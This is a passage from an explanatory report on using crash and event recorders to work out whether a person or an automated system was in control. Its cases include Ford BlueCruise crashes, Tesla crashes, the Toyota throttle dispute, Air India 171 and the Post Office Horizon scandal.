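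Manufacturers have objected to the volume of data as well as the cost. The memory for a simple event log costs almost nothing. Even at 100 bytes each, 2,500 entries would need only 250 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. Sensor measurements and images need much more. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), a conference abstract from June, describes image resolution as still under debate, with data volume as one of the limits.

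Badly chosen triggers make the problem worse. In May 2026, OICA and CLEPA, the European association of parts suppliers, argued that sudden deceleration was too sensitive a trigger for heavy vehicles that must store detailed data for several months, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026). They preferred to rely on detected collisions, along with an airbag-type trigger or a new one. Their objection is reasonable, because frequent false alarms could fill the memory with data from hard braking. But a regulator that narrows the triggers too far will lose detailed records of near misses. A sensible way to limit the burden is to ask crash investigators which data they must have and which would merely be nice to have, as Chen and Hynd did.

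US manufacturers also worry about lawsuits. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), their main trade group, supported the global technical regulation but warned NHTSA that DSSAD data and the other required documents would create "an extensive evidentiary record". American courts give opposing parties broad access to such records, and under the draft regulation an automated system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The group argued that this combination could place an unprecedented legal burden on manufacturers, and asked for protection of trade secrets and internal safety analyses.

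Protecting some internal analyses is reasonable, since engineers may be less candid if every concern they write down can be used against their employer. That argument does not apply to the list of control changes, which contains no engineers' opinions and very little about how the software works. Without the list, the driver of a crashed car may be unable to prove that the system was driving.

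## Rebuilding a timeline from several recorders: two Ford crashes in 2024

No US rule requires a Level 2 car to keep a running log of control changes, so investigators have to assemble one from whatever the car and its manufacturer saved. The NTSB did this for the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es with the same version of BlueCruise, and five sources could have recorded each crash. None covered the entire last minute in either car, and the most important one failed in San Antonio.

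On February 24, 2024, the San Antonio Ford was traveling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of an interstate, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, the Philadelphia Ford hit a Hyundai Elantra that had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius died.

| Source | What Ford designed it to save | San Antonio | Philadelphia | Who could read it |
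|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | 5 seconds before impact, at 5 or 10 readings a second | Complete | Complete | Police |
| Driver-monitoring module | 5 seconds before impact and 1 second after, at 5 readings a second, plus one still image | Complete | Complete | Ford, with a supplier's tool |
| BlueCruise module | 2 seconds before impact and 3.8 seconds after, at 5 readings a second, plus six small images of the road | Nothing | Recorded, but the last 2.8 seconds were invalid | Ford |
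| Telematic One | One reading a second on highways approved for hands-free driving | About 10 minutes, ending 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | Nothing from the trip | Ford |
| Telematic Two | An entry when the driver monitor's status changes | From about 25 minutes to 6 seconds before impact | From about 16 minutes to 23 seconds before impact | Ford |

### San Antonio: inferring that BlueCruise was engaged

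The BlueCruise module should have stored the system's mode, what its sensors detected and pictures of the road ahead, but when Ford decoded the module's data, it found nothing from the crash.

The car's hazard lights were flashing, and its driver-monitoring module saved a full second of data from after the impact. Both facts count against Ford's suggestion of a sudden power loss, but neither rules out a cut or brief dip in the supply to the BlueCruise module alone. The force of the crash doesn't by itself explain the missing data, since the Philadelphia car's speed changed by more in its impact (39.8 mph, against 34.2) and its module still saved a record.

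Ford later said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA. That description is generous, because the system's main recorder saved nothing and nobody could establish why, although the missing data did not cause the crash.

The best substitute is the driver-monitoring module. It saves data only if BlueCruise is engaged, so a record means that BlueCruise was on, if the module worked as Ford described. The timing is less certain, because the NTSB does not explain what the module would have saved if BlueCruise had shut off two seconds before impact. The module also works in both of BlueCruise's modes, hands-free and hands-required, so a record does not show which one was on.

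Other evidence helps with both problems. Telematic Two logged two alerts for the driver to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and both were part of the sequence BlueCruise uses in hands-free mode. Telematic Two's last entry came 6 seconds before impact, a second before the driver-monitoring record begins. For the last 5 seconds, the airbag module recorded a nearly constant speed, no pedal use, and small steering movements that the NTSB attributes to the system keeping the car in its lane. The driver also told police that BlueCruise was on.

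NHTSA analyzed the event data recorders from both fatal crashes and likewise found no braking or evasive steering by the drivers and no braking by the cars. This is a useful check on the NTSB's reading of the data but not additional evidence, because both agencies relied on the same recorders.

An investigator could therefore state the San Antonio result as follows, for both steering and speed:

> One second before impact, give or take about 0.2 seconds, the command taking effect came from the system. BlueCruise was engaged, probably in hands-free mode. It is not known who or what last changed the mode. These findings are based on data from the airbag module, the driver-monitoring module and Telematic Two.

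Telematic Two records mode changes but not whether the driver or the system made them, so the initiator is unknown. In the Telematic One segment, BlueCruise twice dropped from hands-free to hands-required mode, and both times the driver applied force to the wheel within two seconds of the alert. The segment ended too early to show the control state at impact, but his responses suggest that he understood the difference between the modes.

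### Philadelphia: putting the records on one clock

The Pennsylvania State Police put the Philadelphia crash at 3:20 a.m., but the Ford's driver-monitoring module recorded it at 3:16:11. The NTSB used the module's time as its reference. Telematic Two entries are stamped with the time of day, while the crash data from the car's modules are timed from the moment of impact. The driver-monitoring module stored the time of day at impact, which makes it possible to place both sets of data on one timeline.

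The last Telematic Two entry came at about 3:15:48, 23 seconds before impact by the module's clock but more than four minutes before impact by the police time. A reader who relied on the police time might conclude that nobody knew what BlueCruise was doing for the last four minutes of the drive.

The airbag module counts the minutes since the car was switched on, which allows a rough check of the alignment. It put the crash in the 16th minute. Telematic Two's first entry, with the car stationary, came 15 minutes and 52 seconds before impact, which matches. If that entry marks the start of the trip, the alignment can't be wrong by anywhere near four minutes, although it could be wrong by several seconds. The San Antonio records also agree. The airbag module put that crash in the 26th minute, and Telematic Two's entries began about 25 minutes before it.

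The table below lists the Philadelphia records in chronological order. The margins are accurate only if the telematics and the driver-monitoring module kept the same time, and the NTSB gives no figure for any difference between their clocks.

| Time relative to impact | Source | Record | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min 46 s before | Telematic Two | BlueCruise available but not engaged, 77.4 mph | About 1 s |
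| 1 min 43 s before | Telematic Two | Hands-required mode, 77.7 mph | About 1 s |
| 1 min 26 s before | Telematic Two | Hands-free mode, 78.1 mph | About 1 s |
| 26 s before | Telematic Two | Alert to look at the road, hands-free mode, 71.1 mph | About 1 s |
| 23 s before | Telematic Two | Eyes on the road, hands-free mode, 71.1 mph | About 1 s |
| 23 s to 5 s before | None | **No record of the mode** | |
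| 5 s before to impact | Airbag and driver-monitoring modules | Cruise control active, no pedal pressed, no evasive steering | About 0.2 s |
| 2 s before to impact | BlueCruise module | Hands-free mode | About 0.2 s |
| After impact | BlueCruise module | Mode "Off" | About 0.2 s |

No surviving record shows which mode the car was in for 18 seconds, during which it covered more than a third of a mile. The driver-monitoring record implies that BlueCruise was engaged during the last 5 seconds before impact, and the BlueCruise module's data confirm this directly for the last 2 seconds.

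BlueCruise probably stayed on throughout the gap. The car was traveling at 71.1 mph both at the start of the gap and 2 seconds before impact. Telematic Two had also logged earlier changes in BlueCruise's state when neither the driver's gaze nor the alerts had changed, so if BlueCruise had switched off and on again, the program should have logged that too.

The San Antonio data are a reason for caution in drawing conclusions from missing entries. In the last 5 seconds of that trip, the driver's gaze moved between the navigation screen and the road five times, yet Telematic Two has no entries from those seconds. Either the program ignores such short glances or the car never sent its final entries. If the Philadelphia car also failed to send a few seconds of data, most of the lost data would be from the period that its modules covered.

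A brief disengagement 15 seconds before impact would not change who was in control when the car crashed. It would matter more in assessing the driver, because it might show that she had been attending to the car more recently than the other records suggest.

The speed readings are further evidence that the system was controlling the speed. According to the BlueCruise module, the car slowed slightly to 70.7 mph, then began speeding up 1.2 seconds before impact and reached 72.3 mph as it hit the Elantra, although nobody was pressing the accelerator. That is an acceleration of about 0.6 m/s², of which the road's slope of at most 1% could have contributed only about 0.1 m/s². Most likely, a slower car had just moved out of the lane and the cruise control was returning to its set speed, though the NTSB does not offer this explanation.

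The "Off" entry could mislead anyone who reads only the end of the record, because BlueCruise was in hands-free mode up to impact and switched off afterward. The module also logged that the driver overrode the cruise control with the accelerator 0.2 seconds after impact, probably because the crash threw the driver's foot against the pedal. If an investigator had placed the impact half a second too late, the same entries would suggest that the driver pressed the accelerator and BlueCruise switched off before the cars touched.

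### Requests, defaults and missing entries

Even a correctly timed entry can mean something narrower than its label suggests. The BlueCruise module logged a forward collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds before the Philadelphia impact. But the module records when the software requests a warning, not when the car gives one, so nobody knows whether the driver saw or heard anything. This made no difference in Philadelphia, because 0.2 seconds is too short for anyone to react. If the request had come three seconds before impact, an investigator who treated it as a warning might wrongly blame the driver for ignoring it.

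The entries for automatic emergency braking are better designed. The module separately recorded whether the system was on, whether the driver had disabled it, whether the software had requested braking and whether the car had applied it. These entries show that the driver had left the system on and that the software never requested braking. A single field reading "not active" would not have shown whether the driver had turned the system off.

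The module's record of traffic ahead is harder to interpret. Two seconds before impact, it logged a moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right. The Ford was then about 209 feet from the Elantra, so the moving vehicle was beyond the Elantra and one lane over. According to the NTSB, it was probably a Hyundai Genesis, whose driver told police she had swerved around the stopped cars. Tire marks at the scene support her account.

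The module also estimated that the Ford would reach this vehicle in 7.3 seconds. To close 233 feet in that time, the Ford would have to gain on it at about 22 mph, which puts the Genesis at 48 to 49 mph. That speed is only a rough estimate, because the logged distance had not changed 0.2 seconds later, when it should have shrunk by about 6 feet.

The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra from the Ford's driver. With no vehicle in the way, the Elantra would have been in clear view from at least 524 feet away, or about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed. With just 2 seconds of data, the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes.

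For the next six readings, from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the module logged "no vehicle". It also logged the vehicle type as "moving", which is the default when it has detected nothing. These entries accurately record that the software had not identified a vehicle, but the module's own camera image from 1 second before impact shows a car about 100 feet ahead, with what looks like a person beside it.

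The software registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The cruise control would not have slowed for the Elantra either. Ford designed it to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph so that it would not brake for signs and bridges. The lack of braking is therefore not evidence that BlueCruise had disengaged.

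Investigators also have to decide what a missing record means. The Prius's airbag module recorded nothing from the crash. Because the module only records with the ignition on, the NTSB concluded that the car was probably switched off, which fits the police report that it had broken down. The same reasoning would fail for the San Antonio BlueCruise module, which was blank even though BlueCruise was engaged.

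None of the five sources recorded whether Ford's Intelligent cruise control was on. This feature limits the car's speed to the posted limit plus a margin of up to 20 mph, which the driver chooses. The NTSB inferred that it was off in Philadelphia because the car was going over 70 mph in a 45 mph work zone. However, the car's stored map still had the old limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph, so the inference depends on the camera having read the 45 mph signs. It probably did, since the signs were clear and the system gives the camera priority over the map, but no recorder stored the limit the car was using.

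Testimony and photographs can create the same problem. An early NTSB summary of the San Antonio crash reported that a witness said the Honda's tail or hazard lights were not on. The final version says only that she did not recall seeing any lights. In a laboratory, investigators found a stretched filament in one of the Honda's bulbs. Filaments stretch when a crash jolts a lit bulb, so at least one brake or parking light was on.

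The NTSB was less careful about the San Antonio driver's hands. It says he was not touching the steering wheel, based on the still image from 2 seconds before impact, but that image shows only that his hands were out of view. In the Philadelphia image, the wheel is just outside the frame. If the San Antonio camera had a similar view, his hands could have been resting on the wheel without appearing in the picture.

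### Testing the driver monitor in an identical car

The driver-monitoring modules classified both drivers as attentive in the last 5 seconds. In San Antonio, that classification is hard to reconcile with the module's own data, which show the driver looking at the navigation screen for 4 of the 5 seconds. He looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2.

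The monitor issued no alert because it counted only continuous time looking away from the road. It restarted its 5-second timer whenever it detected a glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds (a single reading). A driver could therefore look away for most of a trip and still be classified as attentive.

The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It adds the 4 seconds to the 5 or 8 seconds of looking away that preceded each of the two earlier alerts. But the alert at 29 seconds followed a look that began 34 or 37 seconds before impact, so only about 1 second of that look fell within the 30-second window. The records therefore account for only about 10 to 13 seconds. He was still badly distracted, and the finding does not depend on the higher figure, but the error shows how easily an alert's timestamp can be mistaken for the time of the behavior that caused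 it.

The still image could also mislead by making the driver look as if he were falling asleep. His left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open, but the gaze data place that moment in the middle of his 1.6-second look at the screen, and people's eyelids drop when they look down.

In the Philadelphia crash, the module recorded the driver's gaze as on the windshield for the full 5 seconds, with high confidence. The still image shows her facing forward with her eyes open and holding a dark object in her left hand near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated the scene in an identical car at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, on November 21, 2024, to find out whether the monitor could record a glance at a phone as a glance at the road.

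They adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the image from the crash, and posed a stand-in driver with his face, arms and hands positioned like the woman's. Ford simulated BlueCruise operation in the parked car and connected a screen that showed how the monitor classified each gaze. The stand-in then looked at a series of targets, with and without a phone in his hands.

| What the driver looked at | How the monitor classified it |
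|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Markers low on the windshield | Windshield |
| Markers just below the windshield | Instruments, with one result alternating between instruments and windshield |
| Phone held upright at the top of the wheel | Windshield |
| Phone held sideways at the top of the wheel | Windshield |

The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't see an object between the wheel and the windshield. It estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, and a phone held high enough lies in almost the same direction as the road. The monitor correctly classified nearly all the looks below the windshield, so it was not treating every forward-facing driver as attentive.

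The test was limited to one stand-in driver, a man three inches taller than the woman in the crash, and the NTSB acknowledges that his position may not have matched hers exactly. Investigators also relied on Ford's tools, although the result was unfavorable to Ford. Most importantly, the test shows that a driver could look at a phone without getting an alert, but it doesn't establish that the woman in the crash did so.

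The NTSB concluded that she was likely using her phone, but neither it nor the police could examine the phone's contents, and her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash. She had also been drinking, and the board estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. The module would have recorded her gaze as "windshield" whether she was reading a screen or looking straight at the Elantra and failing to react.

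## Telling a human input from a machine one

A log entry such as "accelerator 100%" or "fuel switch to CUTOFF" records an electrical signal, and the investigator has to decide what produced it. Usually a foot or a hand did. But a jammed pedal, a damaged wire or a software fault can leave the same entry, and an accurate timestamp does not tell these apart. Four questions help:

- Did the sensor register the input before the automation could affect it?
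- Did an independent sensor register the same input?
- Does the physical evidence agree?
- Could one fault have caused the action and also falsified the record of it?

Where a sensor sits matters because automation acts at a particular point between the person's control and the machinery. In most modern cars, cruise control can open the throttle but can't press the accelerator pedal, so it can affect the throttle reading but not the pedal reading. The pedal reading at Katy therefore counts against Full Self-Driving as the source of the acceleration. On the Boeing 777 in the Asiana crash, however, the autothrottle moved the thrust levers with motors, so lever position alone could not show whether a pilot had moved them.

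A second sensor is independent only if it can fail separately from the first. Many accelerator pedals contain two sensors in case one wears out, but both usually send their signals to the same computer. Physical evidence, such as a floor mat caught on a pedal, is valuable largely because a fault in the recording system can't produce it. The limitations printed on an airbag module readout published by NHTSA include advice to use the data "in conjunction with other physical evidence".

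### Spring, Texas

After a crash in Spring, Texas, the first official account was wrong about whether the car had a driver. On the evening of April 17, 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road, hit a tree and caught fire, killing both men inside. First responders found one body in the rear and the other beside the empty driver's seat. Shepardson and Jin report that local police said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat. BNN Bloomberg recounts that this led to speculation that Autopilot had been driving.

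The police were right about where the bodies were after the fire, but they wrongly assumed that both men had been in those places when the car crashed.

That May, the NTSB reported that the owner's home security cameras had filmed him getting into the driver's seat. The car pulled slowly into the road, accelerated out of view and ran off a curve after only about 550 feet. Investigators later recovered a top speed of 67 mph. A car accelerating steadily from rest to that speed would cover the distance in about 11 seconds, and the slow start would have added a little time. To be in the back seat when the car left the road, he would have had to climb there within seconds of setting off, while the car was accelerating hard.

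The fire destroyed the car's main storage device and damaged the airbag module. The NTSB's recorder laboratory repaired the EDR and extracted its data, according to an agency statement quoted by Entrepreneur. KERA News (2021) reported that both front occupants had their seat belts buckled and that the accelerator was pressed as far as 98.8%.

The steering wheel provided evidence independent of any electronics. Its rim was bent, and forensic examiners attributed the damage to an impact. From the wheel and the recorder data, the NTSB found that both front seats had been occupied. It concluded in its final report that the driver had slammed into the airbag, deforming the wheel, and had apparently moved to the back seat afterward, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

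Investigators also tested the automation of another Tesla of the same kind at the crash site. Cruise control would engage, but Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, would not, because the street had no lane lines. Autopilot needs both, so the test was strong evidence that Autopilot had not been in use, but cruise control alone could still have been setting the speed. The pedal data were evidence against that possibility, because cruise control does not press the pedal and the NTSB judged the pedal movements consistent with a driver's.

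Each piece of evidence has a weakness. The video ends before the crash, someone can buckle a belt across an empty seat, and the test car may not have behaved exactly like the one that burned. But these weaknesses are unrelated, and no single fault could account for the video, the bent steering wheel and the pressed pedal. Together, they make a much stronger case for a human driver than any one of them does alone.

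The NTSB also found no use of Autopilot in the time the man had owned the car. That finding would have been less persuasive alone, since such usage records normally come from Tesla. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

### Hands and steering torque

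The pedal data at Spring was a fairly direct measure of what the driver did. A record of "hands on wheel" is often less direct, because many cars infer hand contact from torque, the twisting force on the steering column.

A typical steering torque sensor measures the twist in a thin metal bar between the steering wheel and the motor that helps turn the front wheels. When a driver pushes on the steering wheel, the upper end of the bar turns ahead of the lower end, and the sensor measures the difference. When the motor turns the column and nobody is holding the wheel, the bar barely twists. A driver whose hands rest lightly on the wheel, or pull equally in both directions, may also produce almost no twist.

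The NTSB had to interpret such data after a Tesla Model X on Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018, killing its driver. About six seconds before impact, the car began steering left, out of its lane and into the area dividing the highway from an exit ramp. It then sped up from 62 mph to about 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The system detected the driver's hands on the wheel three times in the last minute, for a total of 34 seconds, but not during the last six seconds.

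The data show that the driver was not applying enough torque for the system to detect, which is only weak evidence that his hands were off the wheel. They are much stronger evidence that he didn't steer, because a driver who turns the wheel against the motor has to twist the torque sensor's torsion bar. A left turn with Autosteer engaged and no detectable driver torque therefore almost certainly came from the system.

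The 34 seconds of force on the wheel are just as easy to misread, because a driver can apply force while looking at something else. The NTSB concluded that the Mountain View driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone, and that torque was a poor way to measure a driver's engagement. The force can also come from an object. In June 2018, NHTSA ordered a company to stop selling a weight that owners attached to a Tesla's steering wheel to suppress the car's reminders to keep their hands on it.

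Investigators can learn more from the raw torque signal than from a yes-or-no entry such as "hands detected", which omits the direction of the torque and the order of events. If torque to the left rises just before the wheel turns left, a person probably started the turn. If the wheel turns first and the torque is in the opposite direction, a person may have been resisting the motor, or the wheel's own weight may have made it lag behind the motor.

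### The dispute over Toyota's throttles

Investigators in both cases assumed that a computer had correctly stored what its sensors measured. In the dispute over unintended acceleration in Toyotas, the plaintiffs challenged that assumption. Drivers said their cars had sped up while they were braking. When NHTSA examined recorders from 58 such crashes in 2010, it found no braking in 35 of them. The obvious explanation is that many drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. A driver who makes this mistake may sincerely remember braking, and will press harder as the car speeds up.

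Congress wanted a closer look at the electronics, so NHTSA asked NASA for help. NASA's engineers spent about ten months testing the throttle system, studying more than 280,000 lines of software and exposing cars to electromagnetic interference. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to explain the high-speed incidents. NHTSA said the known defects were pedals that stuck and floor mats that trapped pedals.

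NASA described two hypothetical ways the throttle could open without the computer storing a fault code. One was a particular pair of failures in the pedal's two sensors. The other was a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitoring system failed to catch. The engineers found no path through the code that would cause such a malfunction, but warned that this did not prove that one could not happen. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood omitted this caveat when he announced that there was "no electronic-based cause" for the high-speed incidents.

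The possibility that software was at fault became central to *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case tried in October 2013. In 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry failed to stop on a highway exit ramp, and the crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had studied Toyota's source code. He testified that one corrupted bit of memory could stop a software task that calculated the throttle opening, and the throttle could then stay open regardless of the pedal. The same task ran several of the safety checks, so its failure could also disable protections that should have caught the problem. The failure might leave no fault code, and restarting the car would erase the corrupted memory. Barr also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the computer's memory had built-in error correction.

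The plaintiffs' team had demonstrated the effect by corrupting memory in running Camrys. That is good evidence of what happens after the task stops, but not of how often it stops on the road. Toyota correctly objected that nobody had identified a particular fault that occurred in Bookout's car.

The tire marks were consistent with either explanation. Bookout left long skid marks, which her lawyers attributed to the parking brake. The marks are good evidence that she was trying to stop, but they don't show what her right foot was doing, because a driver who pulls the parking brake in a panic may still be pressing the accelerator by mistake. Badly overheated front brakes would have been better evidence that she was pressing the brake pedal, since a parking brake usually works only on the rear wheels.

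The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before it decided on punitive damages. The verdict means the jurors considered a defect the more likely cause on the evidence they heard, but they had no recording of the fault.

NASA and Barr contradicted each other less than their supporters suggested. NASA searched thoroughly and did not find a cause of the high-speed incidents, and NHTSA's recorder data make pedal mistakes a likely explanation for many of them. Barr showed that the design allowed a serious fault to go unrecorded, so a missing fault code was weak evidence that Bookout's throttle had worked. Neither finding establishes how many crashes, if any, the software caused.

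### What a second sensor adds

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters so much whether one fault can affect two records. Suppose a car accelerates into a wall, and an investigator starts with even odds between two explanations: the driver floored the accelerator, or a fault opened the throttle while nobody was touching the pedal.

This example assumes that the pedal sensor always reads 100% when the driver presses the pedal to the floor, and that a fault that opens the throttle has a 10% chance of also making the sensor read 100%. A reading of 100% is then ten times as likely if the driver pressed the pedal as if a fault opened the throttle. If the two causes were equally likely before considering the reading, the odds are now 10 to 1 that the driver did it, a probability of about 91%.

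A second sensor that is just as reliable and also reads 100% multiplies the odds by ten again, to 100 to 1, if it is fully independent of the first. If every fault that falsifies the first reading also falsifies the second, the sensors were bound to agree, and the odds stay at 10 to 1.

Most real pairs of sensors probably fall in between. Suppose half of the faults that falsify the first reading also falsify the second, and the other half leave it with the usual 10% chance of being wrong. If the first reading is false, the chance that the second is also false is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The second sensor therefore multiplies the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8.

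| Share of faults falsifying the first reading that also falsify the second | Second sensor multiplies the odds by | Final odds that the driver pressed the pedal | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 53 to 1 | 98.1% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 18 to 1 | 94.8% |
| All | 1 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

Even a 10% overlap nearly halves the final odds. A third or fourth sensor connected to the same computer would not help much, but a bent steering wheel or a separate camera could help a great deal.

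The starting odds matter too. An investigator who initially thought a fault ten times as likely as a pedal mistake would end at 10 to 1 in favor of a pedal mistake if the sensors were independent, but only at even odds if they shared every fault. Much of the Toyota dispute was about numbers like these. Nobody had a reliable figure for how often a software fault opens the throttle or falsifies a pedal reading, so experts could accept the same recorder data and still disagree about what the driver did.

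### Air India flight 171

The same uncertainty about a shared fault affects the investigation of Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Each engine had a fuel control switch in the cockpit with two positions, RUN and CUTOFF. The *Preliminary Report* (2025) from India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB), published a month after the crash, gives the recorded sequence.

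| Time (UTC) | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | The airplane lifts off |
| About 08:08:42 | It reaches 180 knots, and immediately afterward both fuel switches change from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart |
| About 08:08:47 | An emergency turbine begins supplying hydraulic power |
| About 08:08:52 | The engine 1 switch changes back to RUN |
| 08:08:56 | The engine 2 switch changes back to RUN |
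| About 08:09:05 | A pilot makes a mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | The recording stops |

On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other answers that he did not. The AAIB paraphrased the exchange without identifying the speakers or saying when it took place.

Both engines slowed after the switches changed, so the CUTOFF entries reflect a real fuel cutoff, not just a recording error. But the slowing doesn't show whether someone moved the switches or the aircraft's systems treated an electrical fault as a switch movement. The pilot's question, recorded separately by the microphone, is evidence that he believed the other pilot had cut off the fuel. He may have seen a hand move, or he may have seen only a switch position or a warning and assumed the other pilot was responsible.

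The airplane had two flight recorders, and investigators could not read the rear one by conventional means. A second readable copy would have protected against damage to the first, but it probably would not have been an independent check on the switches, because the two recorders were similar and recorded the same kinds of data. A false signal from the switches could have reached both.

In the wreckage, investigators found both switches in RUN, which fits the recorded return to RUN but doesn't show how they first came to read CUTOFF. The positions of controls after a crash can also be misleading. Investigators found the thrust levers near idle, although the recorder showed them at takeoff thrust until impact.

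The recorded one-second gap between the switches may be less precise than it looks. The AAIB does not give the sampling rate, and if the recorder checked both switches together once a second, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost two seconds. Some commentators have treated the gap as a sign that a person moved one switch and then the other, which is one possible reading.

A third possibility is that something knocked the switches by accident. Each has a lock that should prevent this. In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that some Boeing 737s had similar switches with the lock disengaged, and suggested inspections. Air India did not carry them out because they were not mandatory. In July 2026 the Indian government told parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in the locking mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects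 found in fuel switch* (2026). That makes accidental movement less likely, but doesn't exclude an electrical fault elsewhere. Business Today's *Air India AI 171 crash* (2026) reports that the complete thrust control module, which includes the switches, was still being inspected at the manufacturer.

The Federation of Indian Pilots argues for a systems or electrical failure. Its simulator tests suggest that the switches stayed in RUN during the first seconds of the flight, according to Chitra's *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash*. A simulator can expose a timeline that doesn't fit the way its programmers expect the airplane to behave, but it can't reproduce a fault they didn't know about or show that such a fault happened on this flight.

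Better timing of the emergency turbine's deployment could resolve part of the dispute. The turbine drops into the airflow when the airplane loses its normal power. The AAIB wrote that airport video showed it deploying "immediately after lift-off", but did not give a time for the image. If the turbine came out before the switches changed, something else had probably interrupted the power. If it came out afterward, as it should when both engines lose fuel, its deployment fits the switch record but doesn't help establish whether a person or an electrical fault caused the change. Investigators would need to align the video's clock with the flight recorder's to within about a second.

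The preliminary report remains the latest official account of the evidence. It does not say how or why the switches changed to CUTOFF, so who or what initiated the change is still officially unknown. The Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) stated that the report "does not contain any conclusion". In an interim statement on the first anniversary of the crash, the AAIB repeated that the report was never meant to assign blame (Deccan Chronicle, *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe*, 2026). The government told India's Supreme Court on November 18, 2026, that the final report was two to three weeks away (James, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*, 2026), but the AAIB had not published it by early December.

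## How far courts should trust a machine's own record

An accident board can leave a question open, as India's has so far done with the fuel switches, but a court has to decide its case, often using records that one of the parties controls. Before relying on a log, the court needs evidence that the log is authentic and complete, and that the system that made it was working correctly.

| What the court needs to know | Typical evidence | How this can fail when the other two hold |
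|---|---|---|
| Authentic: did the record come from this machine, and has anyone altered it since? | Custody record, checksum | Someone submits a full and accurate readout from the wrong car |
| Complete: is anything relevant missing? | A list of what the system stores and deletes, numbered entries | A company hands over genuine logs but not the crash snapshot, as in *Benavides v. Tesla* |
| Correct: did the system record what happened? | Tests, error reports, independent records | Accounting software counts one payment twice |

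Proving that a machine's record was copied exactly does not prove that its entries are true. If the original contains a false entry, a perfect copy contains it too, and the checksums still match.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The worst known failure to distinguish between these proofs involved post office branch accounts in Britain. Sub-postmasters are mostly self-employed people who run local branches for the state-owned Post Office. From 1999, the Post Office moved their accounts to Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied and ran. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office demanded the difference, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

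Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, reports over 900 wrongful convictions. Many of those convicted had pleaded guilty to false accounting, often because the Post Office would then drop a charge of theft, so no court tested the records used against them.

Horizon did not work correctly because it had bugs that created false shortfalls. In 2015, a clerk at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen seemed to freeze, and each time the clerk pressed the key again, Horizon recorded another transfer. It counted £32,000 in total, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

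For years the Post Office maintained that nobody outside a branch could alter that branch's accounts in its Horizon system. In December 2019, the High Court's Horizon Issues judgment, in a case brought by about 550 sub-postmasters, found that Fujitsu staff could add, change or delete branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the original version of Horizon, a transaction that Fujitsu inserted could look as though the branch had made it, so an entry under a sub-postmaster's name did not prove that the sub-postmaster had made it. The judgment's finding about remote access doesn't establish how many shortfalls Fujitsu staff caused. Bugs in Horizon may well have caused more of them than the staff did.

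The records were also often incomplete. Fujitsu kept more detailed audit data on each branch, but the Post Office brought many prosecutions without obtaining it. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It held that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss that the defendant had to explain.

Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland through a single Act, which became law on May 24, 2024. Scotland passed its own Act. The Westminster Act excluded cases that the government's benefits department had prosecuted. That department brought roughly 100 prosecutions of sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, and its reviews of them were still under way in late July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over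 subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

A public inquiry into the Post Office scandal published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It covers the harm people suffered and their compensation, and leaves most questions about who was responsible to later volumes. The inquiry found that the scandal may have led 13 people to take their own lives. It also found that a number of Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the organization kept up the fiction that its data were always accurate.

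### The English presumption

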